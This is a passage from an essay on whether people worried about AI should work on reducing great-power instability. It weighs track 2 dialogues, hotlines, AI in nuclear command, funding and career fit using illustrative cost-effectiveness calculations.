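This also changes which research is worth paying for. *Value of Information* describes how to calculate the value of answering one question while others stay open. With a 60% chance of instability and a 20% chance that governments would respond by cooperating, knowing for certain whether instability was coming would be worth 0.030 points, and knowing how governments would respond to it would be worth 0.032. A funder with money for only one study might therefore learn as much from historians of past crises as from another forecast of instability.

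## Should people worried about AI work on reducing instability itself?

Most people whose main worry is AI will probably do more good by working on AI directly. Work on relations between states can be better for people who already have diplomatic or regional expertise, and for funders who find small, useful projects that governments neglect.

The main argument for working on instability is that reducing it could lower several risks at once. 80,000 Hours gives two examples from 2022 of hostility blocking cooperation on other problems: China broke off climate talks with the United States in protest at American diplomacy over Taiwan, and Russian delegates reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the treaty that bans biological weapons. Less hostility would also reduce the danger from each of the five routes from war to existential catastrophe listed in its profile of great power conflict: conventional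 fighting, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI, and weapons nobody has invented yet.

The same profile advises most people to work on something else. Clare, its author, guesses that cutting the chance of conflict by a given fraction is at least ten times harder than cutting a specific risk, such as an engineered pandemic, by the same fraction. If reducing conflict lowered five such risks, but each at a tenth of the rate, it would achieve half as much as working on one of them directly. Clare therefore recommends that people work on a specific risk unless they would be at least two or three times more effective at preventing war, though he says he could easily be wrong.

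The case is weaker still for someone who thinks AI is by far the largest danger. Suppose AI poses a risk of 10 percentage points and the other four dangers add up to 1 point. Cutting all five risks by 1% removes 0.11 points, only 0.01 more than cutting AI risk alone by 1%. Hostility is also unlikely to cause all of each risk. If it causes a fifth of each, reducing hostility by 1% removes only 0.022 points.

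### Broad and targeted work

Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) distinguishes broad from targeted ways of influencing the distant future. Broad work, such as improving education, relies on benefits that nobody can foresee in detail. Targeted work aims at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting Earth. Most projects fall between the two, and Beckstead wrote that no one knew where the best opportunities lay.

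The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* uses promoting peace as its example of broad work. Peace can reduce existential risk in countless ways, but each involves a long chain of events. Handing out bed nets, by contrast, saves lives in one way, through a few steps.

Beckstead, arguing for broad work, imagines someone in 1500 who wants people in the future to communicate quickly over long distances. This person could not have designed a telephone, but could have become a teacher or defended science against its political and religious opponents. Brian Tomasik, another writer on effective altruism, similarly argues that an altruist in 1800 would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific issue, but might have guessed that world peace would matter.

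Toby Ord replies that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the 20th century, so targeted work can address known dangers. He adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times as much money. His reply is stronger if AI timelines are short. The benefits of teaching in 1500 had centuries to spread, but a programme that builds trust between governments over a generation won't help if very powerful AI arrives in 2028.

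However, some work on international relations is quite targeted. For example, a meeting of American and Chinese experts about how to report an AI accident addresses a specific risk, so it is more like asteroid defence than a campaign for world peace.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists often compare problems by scale, neglectedness (how few people and resources they attract) and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). 80,000 Hours rates great power war highly on scale but lower on the other two.

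To estimate neglectedness, Clare assumes that 250,000 US government employees work on issues related to great power war and that 5% of their effort goes to the most important questions, which is equivalent to 12,500 people. The same share of 10,000 researchers in think tanks and universities adds 500, for a total of 13,000 before counting other countries. An earlier estimate by 80,000 Hours put the number of people working on existential risk from AI at about 400. If every doubling of a field brought the same progress, and the two problems were equally large and difficult, one more person would achieve about 32 times as much by working on AI risk.

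That ratio is probably out of date, because AI safety has grown. It also depends on who counts as working on each problem. If 2,000 people now worked on AI risk, and only a quarter of the 13,000 worked on preventing the very worst wars, the ratio would fall to 1.6. A large field can also lack people with particular skills, and 80,000 Hours thinks there is a serious shortage of people who understand both international relations and AI.

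Tractability is the bigger problem, because specialists disagree about questions as basic as when deterrence works and whether trade and diplomatic contact make countries more peaceful. Someone could spend twenty years reaching an influential job and still not know what to recommend. Clare therefore suggests trying to improve individual decisions as they arise rather than campaigning for a general policy.

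### A comparison with adjustable inputs

A funder can compare a project on instability with one on AI safety by using this formula for the first:

*reduction in risk per dollar = total risk × share due to instability × fraction of that share removed ÷ cost*

Suppose total existential risk is 15% and instability accounts for a fifth of it, or 3 percentage points. Suppose also that a $1 million programme of unofficial talks has a 1% chance of producing an agreement that would not otherwise happen, and that the agreement would remove 3% of the risk from instability. On average, the programme removes 0.03% of 3 points, or 0.0009 points. If a $10 million AI safety project removes 0.1% of a 10-point AI risk, it removes 0.01 points.

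The table converts both to the reduction that $100 million would buy at the same rate. All the inputs are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

| Change to the inputs | Talks (points) | AI safety (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Instability causes 10% of total risk | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| Instability causes 40% of total risk | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Talks have a 0.1% chance of an agreement | 0.009 | 0.10 |
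| Talks cost $3 million | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| The AI project removes 0.02% of AI risk | 0.09 | 0.02 |

People might disagree by a factor of four about how much of the risk comes from instability, but they could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about the chance that talks produce an agreement. Evidence about particular projects therefore matters more than another estimate of the total risk from instability.

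### Unofficial dialogues between experts

In track 2 diplomacy, people outside government, such as scientists and retired officials, hold unofficial talks with their counterparts from a rival country. *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, by Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that helps entrepreneurs give money away, explains how these talks could affect policy. Participants can work out technical solutions that governments have not had time to consider, then take them home to officials they know. They can also stay in touch when official talks break down. Founders Pledge advises against funding dialogues that have no link to policymakers.

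The best-known success is the Pugwash Conferences, where American and Soviet scientists began meeting in 1957. Many of the Americans believed that defences against nuclear missiles would fuel the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022) is Rani Martin's case study of whether the conferences helped change the Soviet position.

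Martin concludes that they probably did. The Soviet scientists had good access to decision-makers, and political leaders already had other reasons to want an agreement. But Martin found only weak evidence that the scientists changed their government's view, and thought it about equally likely that the leaders would have agreed to limits anyway. The treaty may also have mattered less than the limits on offensive missiles agreed in the same year, and Pugwash probably had little influence on those.

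Martin deliberately chose a famous success, because a few large successes may account for most of the value of such work. The case shows how much a dialogue might achieve, but a funder also needs to know how many other dialogues achieved nothing, which this case can't show.

Wider reviews do not provide that number. In *Track 2 Dialogues*, a review of research on dialogue for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023) call some of the evidence "dubious" and find none on some questions. They also warn that the wrong kind of dialogue can make a conflict worse. Their review covers long-running conflicts between identity groups, so its lessons may not apply to dialogue between American and Chinese AI experts. According to an earlier USIP study, relatively few comparative evaluations had looked for effects beyond the participants.

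Dialogues can also do harm. Participants may gather intelligence or exaggerate their own country's abilities, which could push a rival to race harder. Founders Pledge recommends asking for evidence of claims about abilities, briefing participants on the risks, and keeping governments informed so that the talks do not undermine official diplomacy.

### Hotlines and incident channels

Outsiders have influenced crisis communication before. Research by the economist Thomas Schelling helped motivate the hotline between Moscow and Washington. At little cost, researchers today could draft a short list of AI incidents that the United States and China should report through their new channel, or design exercises in which officials practise using it.

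The evidence for a wider communications network consists mostly of opinions from the nuclear survey by Williams and colleagues. Experts and superforecasters gave figures that disagree about whether money would do more for the network or for failsafe reviews. Experts thought $500 million of funding would raise the chance of failsafe reviews from 15% to 30%, and that the reviews would cut nuclear risk by 20%. Superforecasters expected a rise from 7% to 10% and a cut of 10%. Using each group's estimate of the total risk, the money would buy:

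- experts: 0.15 × 0.20 × 5% = 0.15 percentage points
- superforecasters: 0.03 × 0.10 × 1% = 0.003 percentage points

Spending the same sum on the network would reduce risk by 0.125 points on the experts' figures and 0.012 on the superforecasters'. That is less than the reviews would achieve on the experts' figures, but four times as much on the superforecasters'. Both groups thought the network would reduce risk more than the reviews if governments adopted it, so the results differ because the groups disagreed about how much spending could change the chance of adoption.

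### AI in nuclear command

Trump and Xi have agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but it would be hard to check whether either country was complying. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why. It describes a project by Metaculus and the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, to estimate whether confidence-building measures between the United States and China would succeed. These are steps, such as giving notice of missile tests, that make a state's intentions clearer to its rivals.

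The first round of forecasts covered the dangers, not whether the measures would work. Metaculus's professional forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would make a neural network an essential part of its nuclear command system by 2028 and that the public would know about it by 2038. For China, they gave 15%. One forecaster's reasoning shows how much secrecy matters:

- United States: 60% chance of doing it × 35% chance that the public finds out = 21%
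- China: 70% × 15% = about 10%

This forecaster thought China was more likely to use AI in this way, but less likely to be found out. The question also covered uses such as planning missile trajectories and removing noise from signals. A government could use AI for both and still truthfully say that a human decides whether to launch. Researchers could help by specifying which uses an agreement should cover and how to test those systems for errors.

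The forecasters also gave a 19% chance of an air or sea incident between American and Chinese forces that causes military casualties before 2028. Confidence-building measures might be more useful here, because both sides can see ships and aircraft. The forecasters thought that rising tension could itself make crews more careful.

### Limiting a nuclear war after it starts

Most people who work on nuclear risk try to prevent the first explosion. Some researchers instead study how to end a nuclear war before it destroys whole countries. Leaders would need, for example, a way to communicate after attacks on their command systems, and terms on which both sides could stop.

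The value of this work depends heavily on whether anyone could control a nuclear war. Participants in the Carnegie Endowment's forecasting workshops disagreed partly because they held different views on this. Plans for ending a war will rarely help if escalation is nearly automatic, but they could save hundreds of millions of lives if leaders would have days to negotiate. Leaders who believe they can control a nuclear war may also be more willing to risk one.

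For someone focused on AI, this mainly protects against one effect of instability. It could stop a crisis over AI from ending civilisation, but it would do little to make the AI itself safer.

### Steadying American democracy

Strong democratic institutions could make leaders answer to the people who would suffer in a war and make it harder to seize power with AI. 80,000 Hours briefly mentions strengthening such institutions, along with helping to elect less warlike politicians. Clare is unsure how important or feasible either would be, and recommends work on foreign policy and weapons instead.

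American parties and donors already spend billions on elections, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Charities cannot legally support candidates, and AI safety groups that became closely associated with one party might lose all influence when the other won.

Narrower reforms look more promising because either party could benefit from them. For example, Congress could require AI systems to be independently tested for secret loyalties before the armed forces use them. Nobody has measured how much this would reduce the risk of a coup, but it is much more directly related to AI than general voting reform.

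### How much money the field has

Philanthropic funding for this work is small. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists $1.68 million in grants during 2025, of which about $930,000 went to diplomatic dialogues. The grants included:

- $250,000 for talks on nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks between American, Chinese and Russian experts;
- $200,000 for American and Chinese experts to discuss AI and biosecurity;
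- $250,000 for talks on AI between experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan;
- $400,000 for research on ending a nuclear war.

Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* describes the organisation as one of the largest funders of unofficial diplomacy on catastrophic risks. If grants of this size are enough to make it one of the largest, this diplomacy is much more neglected than Clare's estimate of 13,000 people suggests.

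Several foundations also pool money for nuclear projects. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that they gave $5.44 million to 12 projects, out of nearly 500 applications. A $440,000 award supports crisis channels between nuclear-armed rivals, and a $385,000 award supports research on confidence-building measures between the United States and China. A second round offers $50,000 to $1 million per project, with decisions likely in late autumn or winter 2026 (Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks*).

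It is unclear whether more donations would help. The consortium turned down about 97% of applicants, but outsiders don't know how many of those projects were good. The Founders Pledge fund received $8.25 million in 2025 and had $7.46 million left in December, more than four times what it had granted that year. It planned to spend most of that balance over the following quarters. The three latest direct grants listed in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, from June and July 2026, total about $796,000 and all support AI governance or testing. Donors should ask which dialogue or project would go unfunded without their money.

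### Avoiding a war and losing one

A policy that makes war less likely can also change who would win. Suppose there is a 20% chance of war between a democracy and a dictatorship, and the dictatorship would win 30% of the time. The war would add 2 points to existential risk whoever won. A victory for the dictatorship would add 5 more, because it might make its rule permanent. The expected addition to risk is

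*0.20 × (2 + 0.30 × 5) = 0.70 points*

Now suppose the democracy cuts its armed forces. This reassures the dictatorship and lowers the chance of war to 15%, but it raises the dictatorship's chance of winning to 50%:

*0.15 × (2 + 0.50 × 5) = 0.675 points*

The cut is slightly better overall. But if a dictatorship's victory added 10 points instead of 5, the cut would raise the risk from 1.00 to 1.05. The two policies are equally good when a victory adds about 6.7 points, and few people could confidently say whether the true figure is higher or lower. The calculation also leaves out what a stronger dictatorship could gain by threats alone.

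Building up forces might deter a rival or provoke one. 80,000 Hours notes that some researchers think nuclear arsenals have made great power wars less likely but smaller wars more likely.

A small funder can mostly avoid this dilemma by choosing projects that don't shift the balance of power. Checking warning systems for faults, for example, protects both sides from an accidental war, whoever is stronger. Leaders who trust a hotline may still take more risks in a crisis, but projects like these are much more clearly stabilising than chip controls, military budgets or promises to defend Taiwan.

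### Who should choose this work

Someone who speaks Mandarin, knows how China's government makes decisions and understands AI has a rare combination of skills. They could easily be several times more useful in US–China AI policy than in technical research, which would meet Clare's condition for working on conflict. Former diplomats and senior military officers also have an advantage, because they can bring influential people to a meeting and pass the results to governments.

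Officials can have a large effect without changing jobs. The US State Department's Global Threat Reduction programme spends about $90 million a year to prevent the spread of dangerous weapons. A manager who made it 5% more effective would add the equivalent of $4.5 million a year, more than twice what the Founders Pledge fund granted in 2025. Non-citizens can rarely take American national security jobs, but 80,000 Hours thinks they could do valuable work in India or a major NATO country. It is much less sure how people could help in Russia or China.

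For students, the decision depends more on when they expect very powerful AI. Learning a language and building a career in foreign policy can take a decade, which is too long if such AI is only a few years away. A student who expects it that soon would probably do better to start in AI policy and specialise in China within that field. One who expects it in the 2040s has time to become a regional expert.

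Technical AI researchers should usually stay in their field. They can still spend a few days a year at a dialogue with officials and diplomats, who may need someone to explain which safety measures would work. Researchers who want to do more can help develop the tools for verifying an AI agreement, since that work needs engineers as well as diplomats.
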